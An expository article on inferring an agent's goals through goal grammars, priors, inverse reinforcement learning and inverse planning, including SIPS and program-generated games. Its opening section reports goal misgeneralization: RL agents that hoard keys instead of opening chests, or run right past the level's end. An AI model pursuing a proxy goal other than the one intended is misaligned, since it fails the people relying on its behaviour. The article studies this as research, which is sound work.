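# Goal grammars and program induction for generating an agent's candidate objectives

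## Why an observer needs a way to generate goals

Goal inference means working out what an agent is pursuing from what it does. The agent may be a robot, an animal, a person or a trained neural network. Every method starts with candidate goals, which are hypotheses about what the agent is pursuing, stated precisely enough to score behaviour. The simplest way for an observer to get candidates is to write them by hand, but a handwritten list contains only the goals that somebody thought of. A goal grammar replaces the list with a small vocabulary of basic conditions, such as "the agent holds a key", and rules for combining them. The rules generate a very large family of goals, most of which nobody has written out, and the observer searches that family for goals that explain the behaviour well. When the goals are written as code, this search is a case of program induction, the inference of a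 program from examples of what it should produce.

The basic terms come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. At each step the world is in some state and the agent takes an action, which leads to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. A reward function assigns a number to each step. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write it as $R(s,a,s')$, a function of the state before, the action and the state after, and use "goal" as a synonym. The return of an episode is the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. An optimal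 policy is one with the highest expected return.

Reinforcement learning goes from a reward function to a policy. The observer has to go from behaviour back to the reward.

### The keys-and-chests experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that shows why it is hard to infer an agent's goal from its behavior. The researchers adapted a game from Procgen, a suite of arcade-like games with automatically generated levels. The agent, a neural network that sees the pixels of the screen, moves through a maze of keys and chests. It picks up a key by touching it. If it touches a chest while holding at least one key, the chest opens and uses up one key. The agent earns a reward for every chest it opens and nothing for keys.

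The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys. Langosco and colleagues then put the trained agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, without changing the reward. An agent trying to open chests would now need only half the keys. The trained agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, and its average reward was much lower than in training. Occasionally, it spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys shown in the inventory display in the top right corner of the screen.

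This is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues described the apparent goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggested that the network may have learned this goal because keys gave more frequent feedback than chests and were correlated with reward during training.

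Abdel Sadek and colleagues later rebuilt the maze on a 13-by-13 grid, with 3 keys and 10 chests in the common training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test levels. Under ordinary training, the agent kept collecting too many keys until about one in ten training levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. They also wrote the rival goal as a reward, for example $1-\eta$ for each key and $\eta$ for each chest, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. The agents that did badly at opening chests in the test levels did well under this reward, although nobody had trained them on it, so they could still get around a maze. But a high score under one rival goal does not rule out other goals that would have produced much the same path.

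At least five goals fit the training behaviour, in the loose sense that a capable agent with that goal would have gathered keys and opened chests at a good rate while chests were plentiful:

- Open chests. Keys matter only as a means.
- Collect keys. The agent opens chests because it keeps running into them.
- Collect anything that can be picked up. In these mazes only keys answer to that description, so the goal looks exactly like "collect keys" until somebody leaves, say, a gem on the floor.
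- Collect keys and open chests, each for its own sake. This is the weighted goal of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.
- Collect every key, and only then open chests. An agent with this goal would steer round a chest that lay on its way to the next key.

The many-keys mazes are strong evidence against "open chests" but do little to distinguish between the other four goals. The agent's attempts to reach the inventory display suggest another goal, "go to whatever looks like a key on the screen", which few people would have written down before seeing this behavior.

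Langosco and colleagues conceded that other objectives might explain what their agents did, and for their purpose a single plausible one was enough. In another of their games, CoinRun, they tested two candidates against each other. The agent had learned to run to the right-hand end of the level, which could mean "move right" or "move to the wall". When they made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right". They could run this test because somebody had thought of the wall as a possible goal. They reported no comparable test for keys and chests.

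### From behaviour back to reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the backward problem its standard form, which is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn and to build agents that behave well in a given domain, and they argued that a reward function is often a far more compact description of behaviour than a policy. In the maze, for example, a policy must specify an action for every arrangement of walls, keys and chests, while "one point per chest" fits on a line and can also be used to predict behaviour in mazes the agent has never entered.

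Inverse reinforcement learning, as the problem has come to be known, fits in one formula. In the notation of *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), slightly simplified, the observer who sees a policy $\pi$ looks for the set

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi)=\{\, r \;:\; \pi(s)\in\arg\max_a Q^*(s,a;r)\ \text{ for every state } s \,\}.$$

Here $Q^*(s,a;r)$ is the highest expected return available after taking action $a$ in state $s$ if $r$ is the reward function. The set contains every reward function under which the agent's choices were optimal.

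The set of goals that fit an agent's behavior never has just one member. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that even a reward of zero everywhere belongs to it, because all actions then tie for best. Doubling every reward also leaves the agent's choices unchanged. An observer can tolerate these ambiguities. It is more troublesome when two goals imply the same behavior in every situation seen so far but different behavior in some other. Langosco and colleagues, following earlier work by Amin and Singh, call this experimental unidentifiability and note that goal misgeneralization can arise from it. In the few-keys mazes, "open chests" and "collect keys" came close to being such a pair.

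Since many explanations survive, an observer does better to spread belief over them than to pick one. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined prior knowledge with the evidence of an expert's actions to obtain a probability distribution over reward functions. For a set $G$ of candidate goals, an initial state $s_0$ and actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$, Bayes' rule reads

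$$P(g\mid s_0,a_{1:t})=\frac{P(g)\,P(a_{1:t}\mid s_0,g)}{\sum_{g'\in G}P(g')\,P(a_{1:t}\mid s_0,g')}.$$

The prior $P(g)$ is the observer's belief in goal $g$ before watching. The likelihood $P(a_{1:t}\mid s_0,g)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $g$ would act as this one did. Inverse planning computes it from what a planner with that goal would do. The left-hand side is the posterior, the observer's belief after watching. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) applies the rule directly, computing the numerator for each possible goal and then dividing by the total.

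Dividing by the total over $G$ makes the posteriors of the goals in $G$ add up to 1 whatever the evidence, even when the agent's actual goal is missing from $G$. A goal outside $G$ has a prior of zero, and zero times any likelihood is zero. Each posterior becomes the prior for the next update, so further observation can't raise that goal's probability.

As an invented example, suppose an observer of the maze lists only "open chests" and "collect keys", gives each a prior of one half, and sees a trajectory that has probability 0.001 under "open chests" and 0.02 under "collect keys". The posterior for "collect keys" is 0.02/0.021, or about 95%. But suppose the agent's real goal was to collect every key and only then open chests, and the trajectory has probability 0.2 under that goal. If the observer adds the real goal and gives all three goals equal priors, the real goal's posterior is about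 90% and that of "collect keys" drops to 9%. "Collect keys" is still twenty times as probable as "open chests", so the observer had compared those two correctly, although neither was the real goal.

An observer might notice the problem from the denominator, which is small when every goal on the list explains the behaviour badly, but would need something to compare it with. In a separate gridworld experiment, Langosco and colleagues compared the probability of a trajectory averaged over a list of goals with its probability averaged over "devices", policies that map what is in front of the agent to an action without using a goal. For a policy that wandered at random until it hit a memorised path, the negative log probability was 72 under the goals and 69 under the devices (lower means a better fit), and they classed it as no agent. This kind of check can show that the list fits poorly, but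 not what is missing from it. An agent with an elaborate goal that nobody had listed might also fail the check.

### Three ways to write the list

The simplest choice for $G$ is a handwritten set of goals. In the same gridworld, Langosco and colleagues used one goal for each accessible square ("be on this square"), plus the actual goal location, all with equal priors. This set covers every goal of reaching one square, but no goal with two stops. They noted that for larger problems, a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and the computation soon becomes intractable. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* that computational models of human goal inference had likewise assumed a small, fixed set of goals, which left open how people come up with plausible goals in the first place.

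Much of inverse reinforcement learning represents the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, describes the task as a search for the parameters of a reward function that best explain an expert's behaviour. In the linear case the reward is $R(s,a)=w^\top\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ lists measurable features of a step, such as "picks up a key" and "opens a chest", and $w$ holds one weight for each. The observer looks for weights under which an optimal agent would accumulate the same discounted feature totals as the expert. Because the weights vary continuously, this family of rewards is infinite, and it includes "open chests", "collect keys" and every mixture of the two. But with only these two features, opening a chest always adds the same reward, so no choice of weights can make chests count only after the last key is gone. Someone would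 have to think of that condition and add it as a feature. The 2026 review says that features inevitably miss factors the expert cared about.

How much that matters depends on what the observer wants. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Abbeel and Ng, assumes a reward that is a linear combination of known features. It shows that their algorithm performs close to the expert by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. This result is useful for copying a driver, but it is little help to an observer who wants to predict what the maze agent will do once the proportions of keys and chests change, because that depends on which of the near-equivalent goals the agent has.

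A grammar specifies basic conditions and rules for combining them, so the goals don't have to be listed in advance. With ten basic conditions, a single rule of the form "first A, then B, then C" generates a thousand goals. Nobody has to write "collect every key, and only then open chests" by hand if the vocabulary contains "no key remains" and "a chest opens" and the rules can require one condition to be met before another.

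Zhi-Xuan and colleagues studied a simpler related problem in Block Words, a game in which people guess the word that somebody is spelling with lettered blocks. Earlier versions of the task specified between 5 and 20 possible words. This version allowed any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 candidates per scene. Because goals in this game have parts, an observer who sees *n* placed on top of *g* can propose "song" by completing the fragment. Exact inference takes computation proportional to the number of goals, so their model instead proposed a handful of words from such fragments and discarded those that made the player's moves irrational. Its guesses overlapped with those of human participants slightly more (0.33 to 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match) than exact inference over every word did (0.31). This small difference suggests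 that an observer can do without the full list if it has a good way to propose candidates. However, the model still drew its proposals from a dictionary, so it could not propose a word outside it.

A grammar assigns a prior of zero to any goal that its vocabulary and rules cannot express, just as a handwritten list does to any goal missing from it. For example, a grammar whose only condition about keys is "the agent holds a key" cannot express "go to whatever looks like a key on the screen". A goal that the grammar can express but the search never reaches is also excluded in practice.

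An observer needs a grammar, a prior that ranks the grammar's goals before any behaviour is observed, and inverse planning to score them afterwards. The goals also need a language. One option is temporal logic, whose formulas state conditions on a whole trajectory with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". Another is reward machines, which are finite-state machines that give rewards as events occur, so that a reward can depend on history. A third is reward programs, which are executable code that returns a score for a state or a trajectory. All three rely on atomic predicates, the yes-or-no conditions that the grammar does not break down further, and on a labelling function that determines which predicates are true in each raw state. Since many expressions can describe the same goal, the observer has to merge duplicates. Library learning can then extend the language by turning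 recurring fragments into new building blocks. Some goals will still be beyond what the language can express or a search can reach, and it is unclear whether a trained network like the one in the maze has a goal compact enough to write down.

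## How a grammar generates goals and ranks them in advance

The keys-and-chests maze is small enough for a complete goal grammar to fit on a page. An invented one can start from four atomic predicates:

- *holding*: the agent holds a key
- *nokeys*: no key is left on the floor
- *opened*: a chest opened on the step just taken
- *nochests*: no closed chest is left

Six operators build larger expressions out of these. "Not", "eventually" and "always" take one expression, while "and", "or" and "until" take two. They have their usual meanings from temporal logic, adapted to episodes that end. If $\varphi$ and $\psi$ stand for any two expressions, the meanings at step $t$ of a trajectory are:

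| Expression | True at step $t$ when |
|---|---|
| not $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is false at step $t$ |
| eventually $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true at step $t$ or at some later step |
| always $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true at step $t$ and at every later step |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | both are true at step $t$ |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | at least one is true at step $t$ |
| $\varphi$ until $\psi$ | $\psi$ is true at step $t$ or at some later step, and $\varphi$ is true at every step from $t$ to just before that one |

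A trajectory satisfies a goal if the expression is true at step 0. "Eventually *nochests*" means that the agent eventually opens every chest. "(Not *opened*) until *nokeys*" means that the agent collects every key and opens no chest until it has. Joining the two with "and" gives "collect every key, and only then open chests", which no weighting of the two features in the linear reward could express.

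In a maze with two keys and one chest, one agent picks up a key at step 1, picks up the other key at step 2 and opens the chest at step 3. This trajectory satisfies "(not *opened*) until *nokeys*" because *opened* is false at steps 0 and 1 and *nokeys* becomes true at step 2. Another agent picks up one key, opens the chest at step 2 and then picks up the other key. This trajectory fails the same goal because *nokeys* is still false when the chest is opened. Both trajectories satisfy "eventually *nochests*".

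### How many goals the grammar generates

The size of an expression is the number of predicates and operators in it, so "(not *opened*) until *nokeys*" has size four. There are four expressions of size one. Anything larger has an operator at the top. If that operator takes one expression, the expression inside it has size $n-1$. If it takes two, their sizes add up to $n-1$. The number of expressions of size $n$ is therefore

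$$N(n)=3N(n-1)+3\sum_{i=1}^{n-2}N(i)\,N(n-1-i),\qquad N(1)=4.$$

For size three this gives $3\times 12+3\times 4\times 4=84$.

| Size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions | 4 | 12 | 84 | 540 | 4,068 | 31,212 |

The goal "Collect every key, and only then open chests" is one of 251,316 expressions of size seven. At size ten there are about 149 million. Even with only four predicates, each additional symbol eventually multiplies the count by nearly ten.

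These are counts of expressions. There are fewer distinct goals, since "not not *holding*" means the same as *holding*. Many expressions are also useless as goals. *Holding* on its own is evaluated at step 0, before the agent has acted. Of the 84 expressions of size three, 36 contain no temporal operator, so they describe only the starting state, which the agent cannot change.

### A prior from the rules

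An observer with millions of candidates can't set a prior for each by hand. The usual method is to turn the grammar into a probabilistic context-free grammar. Every goal starts as a single symbol, $G$. A rule replaces $G$ either with a predicate or with an operator and one or two new $G$s, and the process repeats until no $G$ is left. Each rule has a probability, and the prior of the finished expression is the product of the probabilities of the rules used along the way, as *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* (2023) puts it for a grammar of visual concepts:

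$$P(g)=\prod_{r\,\in\,\text{derivation of }g}\theta_r .$$

Suppose each of the four predicates has probability 0.16 and each of the six operators 0.06, which adds up to one. "Eventually *opened*" takes two rules and has a prior of $0.06\times 0.16=0.0096$. "(Not *opened*) until *nokeys*" takes four rules and has a prior of $0.06^2\times 0.16^2\approx 0.00009$. Every factor is below one, so an expression is always less probable than any of its parts, and long expressions tend to be very improbable. Here the shorter goal's prior is about 104 times the longer one's, so by Bayes' rule the two goals become equally probable only when the agent's behaviour is about 104 times as probable under the longer goal.

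The designer has to choose the rule probabilities carefully. With these values, each $G$ produces an average of 0.54 new $G$s, so the process ends. If each two-place operator had a probability of 0.2, the average would be at least 1.2 and some derivations would never finish. The invented values also put 64% of the prior on the four bare predicates, which describe only the starting state. The designer could fix this by requiring a temporal operator at the top of every goal.

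### The choice of primitives

A prior of this kind favours short goals, but which goals are short depends on the vocabulary. Suppose the designer drops *opened* and uses *quiet* instead, meaning that no chest opened on the step just taken. The grammar can express exactly the same goals as before, because *opened* is "not *quiet*". Their priors change a good deal:

| Goal | Prior with *opened* | Prior with *quiet* |
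|---|---|---|
| A chest opens at some point | 0.0096 | 0.0006 |
| No chest opens until the keys are gone | 0.00009 | 0.0015 |

The first goal has become "eventually not *quiet*" and the second "*quiet* until *nokeys*". The second goal, which was about 104 times less probable than the first, is now nearly three times more probable. If the designer instead keeps *opened*, adds *quiet* as a fifth predicate and divides the same 0.64 equally among the five, the first goal is still more probable than the second, but by a factor of about 8 rather than 104.

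Neither vocabulary is the correct one. Choosing one means guessing which conditions matter to the agent, and the observer may do this without noticing. With enough observed behaviour, the observer can correct a bad guess, as long as the goals predict different behaviour. When two goals fit everything the agent has done equally well, their ranking depends only on the prior. Even a prior over all possible programs depends on the programming language, though switching languages changes each program's probability by at most a constant factor.

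### Origins in the language of thought

Cognitive scientists developed these grammars to explain how people learn concepts. They built on what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the language of thought, the idea that the mind forms complex ideas by combining simpler ones according to rules. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, modelled a learner who applies Bayesian inference to a grammar of logical rules. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) works through a derivation in which the start symbol expands step by step into a rule that an object belongs to the category if its third feature is 1 and its second feature is 0. Goodman and colleagues found that their model agreed well with people's judgments in several well-known category-learning experiments, both on average and for individual participants.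 Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman extended the approach to number concepts in 2012. *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017) applies it to formal languages, using a handful of list operations and a random coin flip as primitives. The survey *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) points out that the 2008 model assumes each concept corresponds to a single rule. Goal grammars usually make the matching assumption that each goal corresponds to a single expression.

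### Games that people invented

Real goals are messier than those in the maze. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) collected goals from people and tried to write a grammar for them. Their 2024 preprint of the same title has a long supplement and the same headline figures as the published version.

Online participants each invented a single-player game with a scoring system, set in a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture. The researchers kept 98 games. They excluded, among others, six that were unclear or underspecified and two that were too complex to model, so the sample leans a little towards games that a program can capture.

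The researchers then translated each game by hand into a language based on the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation for planning problems. They extended the language whenever a game contained something PDDL could not express, so its coverage of the 98 games is unsurprising and doesn't show how well it would cover new ones.

A program in this language has a section on how to play and a section on scoring, with optional sections for setting up the room and ending the game. The main temporal operators are "once", for a condition that holds in a single state, and "hold", for one that holds over a stretch of states. "Then" puts them in sequence. Throwing a ball into a bin is written as: once (the agent holds the ball), then hold (the ball is moving and the agent is not holding it), then once (the ball is at rest in the bin). If these three conditions are $A$, $B$ and $C$, the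 toy grammar would need one more operator, "next", to express the pattern as "eventually ($A$ and next ($B$ until $C$))", and it still couldn't award ten points for each ball.

To check the translations, Davidson and colleagues ran the programs on recordings of the participants playing. Of the 249 components in the 98 programs, 226 were satisfied by at least one participant. Of the 98 participants, 56 satisfied every component of their own game. They concluded that the programs capture at least some of what people meant.

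They also counted how often each of 126 structures occurred, where a structure is a temporal operator with the condition under it, regardless of which objects are involved. The five most common accounted for 47.5% of all uses. The most common, with 62 uses, was an object moving while nobody holds it. Another 63 structures appeared only once, making up about 12% of uses. By the standard Good–Turing estimate, roughly one use in eight in a new set of games would therefore involve a structure missing from the sample. Rule probabilities fitted to such a sample would rank the common structures well but give poor predictions for rare or unseen ones.

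### Learning a score and searching with it

Davidson and colleagues wanted to generate new games that people might plausibly have invented. They learned a fitness function, which gives a program $g$ the score

$$f(g)=\theta\cdot\phi(g).$$

Here $\phi(g)$ lists 89 features of the program, each scaled between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ holds a learned weight for each feature. Some features measure the program's size and depth. Others record whether it uses every variable it introduces, how typical its symbol sequences are, and what share of its conditions at least one participant had satisfied during play.

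The weights come from comparing real games with damaged ones. For each human game the researchers made 1,024 corrupted copies, deleting a random branch of the program and growing a new one from the grammar. Training then minimised the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{f(g^+)}}{e^{f(g^+)}+\sum_k e^{f(g_k^-)}},$$

where $g^+$ is a human game and the $g_k^-$ are corrupted ones. The loss is small when the human game scores well above the corrupted games. In a test that trained the function on 78 games and held out the other 20, both groups received nearly the same average score, although the published version still mentions possible overfitting.

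Like a prior, the fitness function ranks goals before anyone observes behaviour, but its scores are not probabilities and include no built-in penalty for length. Simple throwing games still ranked highest. Davidson and colleagues suggest this is because longer programs have more places for errors and because throwing games were common in the sample.

The search for high-scoring game programs used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best example found of each kind of solution. The archive had 2,000 cells. A game's cell depended on how many of its elements resembled each of nine typical ones (such as several sorts of ball throwing, block stacking and sorting objects), how many elements it had in total, and whether the room needed setting up. At each step, the algorithm picked a game from the archive and altered it, for example by regrowing a branch or swapping branches with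 another game. It kept the new game if the matching cell was empty or held a lower-scoring game.

The search began with programs drawn from the grammar, without any of the human games, and considered 6,144,000 candidates. It filled the whole archive with 2,000 games, half of which scored higher than the median human game. The search was maximising that score, so a high score is weak evidence of quality.

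### What the raters thought

Human games occupied only 47 of the 2,000 cells. This let Davidson and colleagues compare human games with two sorts of generated ones: "matched" games, from cells that also held a human game, and "unmatched" games, from cells that held none. They recruited 100 people, each of whom rated three games of every sort without knowing which was which. GPT-4, a language model, turned all the programs into plain English, including those of the human games, so the original wording could not give a game away. These are the average ratings on five-point scales:

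| | Human | Generated, matched | Generated, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Fun to watch | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.02 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Helpful for learning the environment | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.84 |
| Difficult (3 = about right) | 2.58 | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The main analysis found no significant difference between human and matched games on any of the seven scales. Unmatched games did significantly worse than both on the first four. The researchers had dropped the ten unmatched games with the lowest fitness, so the gap might otherwise have been wider.

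The abstract's word "indistinguishable" is a little strong for the matched games. Agreement among the raters was weak, ranging from 0.02 to 0.23 across the seven scales, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Such noise can hide a modest difference. When the analysis also held fitness constant, the human games' lead in human-likeness came close to significance ($P=0.056$). The matched games were not copies, however. Davidson and colleagues checked which recorded stretches of play counted towards each game, and the median pair had an overlap of 0.18, where 1 would mean identical.

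### Why enumeration is not enough

An observer using the toy grammar could list all 35,920 expressions up to size six and score every one. The same approach works poorly in a richer language. Davidson and colleagues drew another 6,144,000 programs directly from the grammar, with rule probabilities fitted to the human games. These programs reached only 251 of the 2,000 cells, and their average fitness was 15, against 36 for the games from the full search. Only 11 of the 6,144,000, or about one in 560,000, passed a basic coherence check that all 98 human games pass. The check requires, for instance, that a program use every variable it introduces, that every element of play affect either the score or the end of the game, and that no condition be redundant.

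A context-free grammar expands each symbol independently of the others, so it can introduce a ball in one place but cannot require the rest of the program to mention it. The grammar also contains no physics, so it permits a bin inside a ball. The knowledge that balls go into bins came from the recordings of play. Without the two features based on those recordings, the share of generated games in which each component had been satisfied by at least one participant fell from 76% to 29%.

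A game can pass the check and still not be sensible. One unmatched game awards points for stacks of blocks and subtracts four for every golf ball that comes to rest in the bin. The supplement also describes a game that ends after five throws of a ball but gives points only for blocks on the desk. Both are well formed, and an agent could pursue either, but the parts within each game have little to do with each other. Goals like these become common as the search moves away from known examples. The fitness function is still somewhat useful there, since among the unmatched games alone, those with higher fitness received higher ratings for human-likeness.

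Davidson and colleagues propose using goal programs as the prior when inferring what a person is trying to do. Their later paper, *Goal inference using reward-producing programs in a novel physics environment* (2025), studies goal inference in a physics game. A prior learned from human games seems a reasonable start when the agent is human, but it could be misleading for a trained network, because a score for human-likeness would probably rank a goal like "go to whatever looks like a key on the screen" near the bottom.

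## Scoring candidate goals by inverse planning

Once the agent starts to act, inverse planning supplies the likelihood of its actions under each candidate goal. It does this with a generative model, a step-by-step recipe for producing behaviour:

1. Draw a goal from the prior.
2. Plan a way to reach that goal from the current state.
3. Choose an action, favouring those that reach the goal at low cost.
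4. Let the action change the state, and record what an observer would see.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the episode ends. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the recorded actions. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) proposes a framework of this kind to explain how people infer the goals behind one another's actions.

The usual rule for step 3 is

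$$P(a\mid s,g)=\frac{e^{-\beta\, C_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-\beta\, C_g(s,a')}}.$$

Here $C_g(s,a)$ is the minimum cost of a plan that starts in state $s$ with action $a$ and achieves goal $g$. In a maze, the cost can be the number of steps. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks low-cost actions. At $\beta=0$ it acts at random, and when $\beta$ is large it almost always takes the lowest-cost action. Researchers call an agent that follows this rule Boltzmann-rational. The likelihood of a whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions.

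The rule has to allow for mistakes. If the simulated agent never made any, one wasted step would give the true goal a likelihood of zero, and no later evidence could raise it. The rule also works for any goal that a planner can pursue, including reward machines and reward code written by a language model. When the goal is a reward function, expected return replaces negative cost.

### One step at a junction

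Suppose the maze agent stands at a junction. If it wants to collect keys, the cheapest plan that starts by going left costs 3 and the cheapest that starts by going right costs 7. If it wants to open chests, the costs are the other way round. With $\beta=1$, an agent collecting keys goes left with probability

$$\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-3}+e^{-7}}\approx 0.982,$$

and an agent opening chests goes left with probability 0.018. The observer starts with a prior of 0.25 for "collect keys" and 0.75 for "open chests", and sees the agent go left. Bayes' rule gives

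$$P(\text{collect keys}\mid\text{left})=\frac{0.25\times 0.982}{0.25\times 0.982+0.75\times 0.018}\approx 0.95.$$

This single step has overturned the prior, but the size of the shift depends on $\beta$. The same step raises the probability of "collect keys" to only 0.48 with $\beta=0.25$, but to 0.999 with $\beta=2$. An observer who sets $\beta$ too high will treat a mistake by the agent as strong evidence of its goal.

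Suppose the observer adds the goal "collect anything that can be picked up" and divides the 0.25 between the two collecting goals, with 0.20 for "collect keys" and 0.05 for the new one. Only keys can be picked up in this maze, so the two goals assign the same probability to any step. After the agent goes left, "collect keys" has a posterior of 0.76 and "collect anything that can be picked up" has 0.19. Both have risen, but their ratio is still 4 to 1, as it was in the prior. More steps in mazes where only keys can be picked up would not change it.

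### Goals built from "and", "or" and "then"

*Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) combined this kind of scoring with a goal grammar. The grammar joins simple goals, such as reaching location A, with "and", "or" and "then", and its prior favours shorter expressions. Each expression allows a set of itineraries. For example, "A and C" allows either order, while "A then C" requires visiting A first. The simulated agent tends to pick the itinerary that requires the least effort and then walks it efficiently. The model calculates a route's likelihood by summing its probability over all the itineraries that the goal allows.

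Suppose A and C are equally close to the agent, and it visits A and then C. The goals "A and C" and "A then C" both fit this route, and their expressions are equally long. But an agent that wanted "A and C" would choose this order only about half the time, so the likelihood favours "A then C" by about two to one. If the agent takes the same route the next day, the ratio becomes about four to one. The people in the experiment also favoured the ordered goal, and more strongly after seeing the route twice.

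The experiment had 33 participants and 19 drawings of routes among three locations. For each drawing, participants rated how likely the agent was to have each of three desires, and the model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.92. A simpler version, which kept the grammar and the prior but only checked whether a route satisfied the goal, reached 0.80. So the grammar and prior account for much of the agreement, and the estimate of what planning adds is imprecise, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.009 to 0.18. Because the three desires in each question were the model's top three, the results show that people rank these goals much as the model does, but not that they would have thought of the same goals.

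### The cost of scoring every goal

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues enumerated desires starting from the shortest expressions, which is feasible with three locations. In general, exact inference requires simulating a plan for every goal at every step. With $G$ goals, a planning budget of $B$ search steps and a trajectory of $T$ actions, the work is proportional to $G\times B\times T$. The toy grammar has 35,920 expressions of up to size six, and scoring them all with $B=100$ and $T=50$ takes about 180 million search steps. Including expressions of size seven raises the total to 1.4 billion.

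The planning budget can be the larger problem. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning traditionally computes a complete policy for each goal before using the observed behaviour, and that policy covers even states the agent never visits. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, avoided this by assuming that the agent doesn't plan that far either. Their simulated agent searches for a plan until a randomly drawn budget runs out. It follows the resulting partial plan, then searches again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens. The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising states first, ranking each by the length of the path to it plus an estimate of the length remaining to the goal.

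Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) is a particle filter, so it tracks weighted guesses, or particles, each consisting of a goal and the plan the agent may be following. After every observation, SIPS extends the plans that have run out and multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of that observation under the particle's goal and plan. When a few particles hold most of the weight, it copies the heavy ones and drops the light ones. An optional step can bring back a goal that was dropped too early. Most particles already have a plan for the next step, so SIPS seldom has to search for a new one.

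The researchers compared SIPS with a Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning baseline that assumes Boltzmann-rational actions. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first given three quarters of a trajectory, and its average running time per step.

| Domain | Goals | SIPS, correct | Baseline, correct | SIPS, seconds | Baseline, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 2.55 | 0.16 |
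| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 0.86 | 154 |
| Block Words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Intrusion detection | 20 | 87% | 5% | 28.0 | 1,069 |

The baseline often failed to finish computing its policies in the larger domains. A second version of the baseline, which received the observed trajectories in advance and focused its computation on them, beat SIPS in all four domains at the same point. Most of the gap in the table therefore comes from unfinished planning rather than a worse scoring method.

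SIPS and the Boltzmann-rational baseline score goals differently when an agent makes a mistake and corrects it. In one maze, the agent set off with a single key, then turned back for another that it needed to reach the blue gem. The baseline kept giving the yellow gem a high probability because it assumes noise in every action, which makes undoing earlier moves fairly likely. SIPS places the noise in the planning, so the return trip counted as evidence of a new plan, and the blue gem became the most probable goal. In a pilot study with eight people and ten trajectories, SIPS's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89, against 0.51 for a version of the baseline that was given the trajectories.

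SIPS reduces the computation needed for planning but not the number of goals. The reported runs used ten particles for each goal on a fixed list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues called this a limitation and suggested probabilistic grammars as a way to overcome it.

### Proposing goals from what the agent has already done

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, the 2024 study of word-guessing with lettered blocks, kept inverse planning but dropped the fixed list. Its algorithm, open-ended SIPS, lets the agent's progress suggest the goals. After each action it goes through the following steps:

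1. Look for a fragment of a word among the stacked blocks, and propose $N$ words that complete such fragments.
2. Simulate how an agent spelling each new word would have acted from the start, and weight the word accordingly.
3. Multiply the weights of the older guesses by the probability of the latest action.
4. Resample the whole collection down to $N$ guesses and merge duplicates.

The weight of a new word $g$ is

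$$w=\frac{P(g,\pi_{1:t},s_{0:t},a_{1:t})}{Q(g\mid s_t,a_t)},$$

where $\pi_{1:t}$ are the simulated plans. The numerator combines the word's prior with how well it explains everything so far. The denominator is the probability that the proposal step would come up with this word. Dividing by it stops a word from gaining credit merely because it comes to mind easily.

In one of the paper's examples, a player puts *i* on top of *nk*, and "pink" seems a likely goal. The player then puts *t* on top of *p*. "Pink" still completes the fragment *ink*, so a method that only completes fragments would keep proposing it. But somebody spelling "pink" would have no reason to cover the *p*, so inverse planning sharply reduces the weight of "pink".

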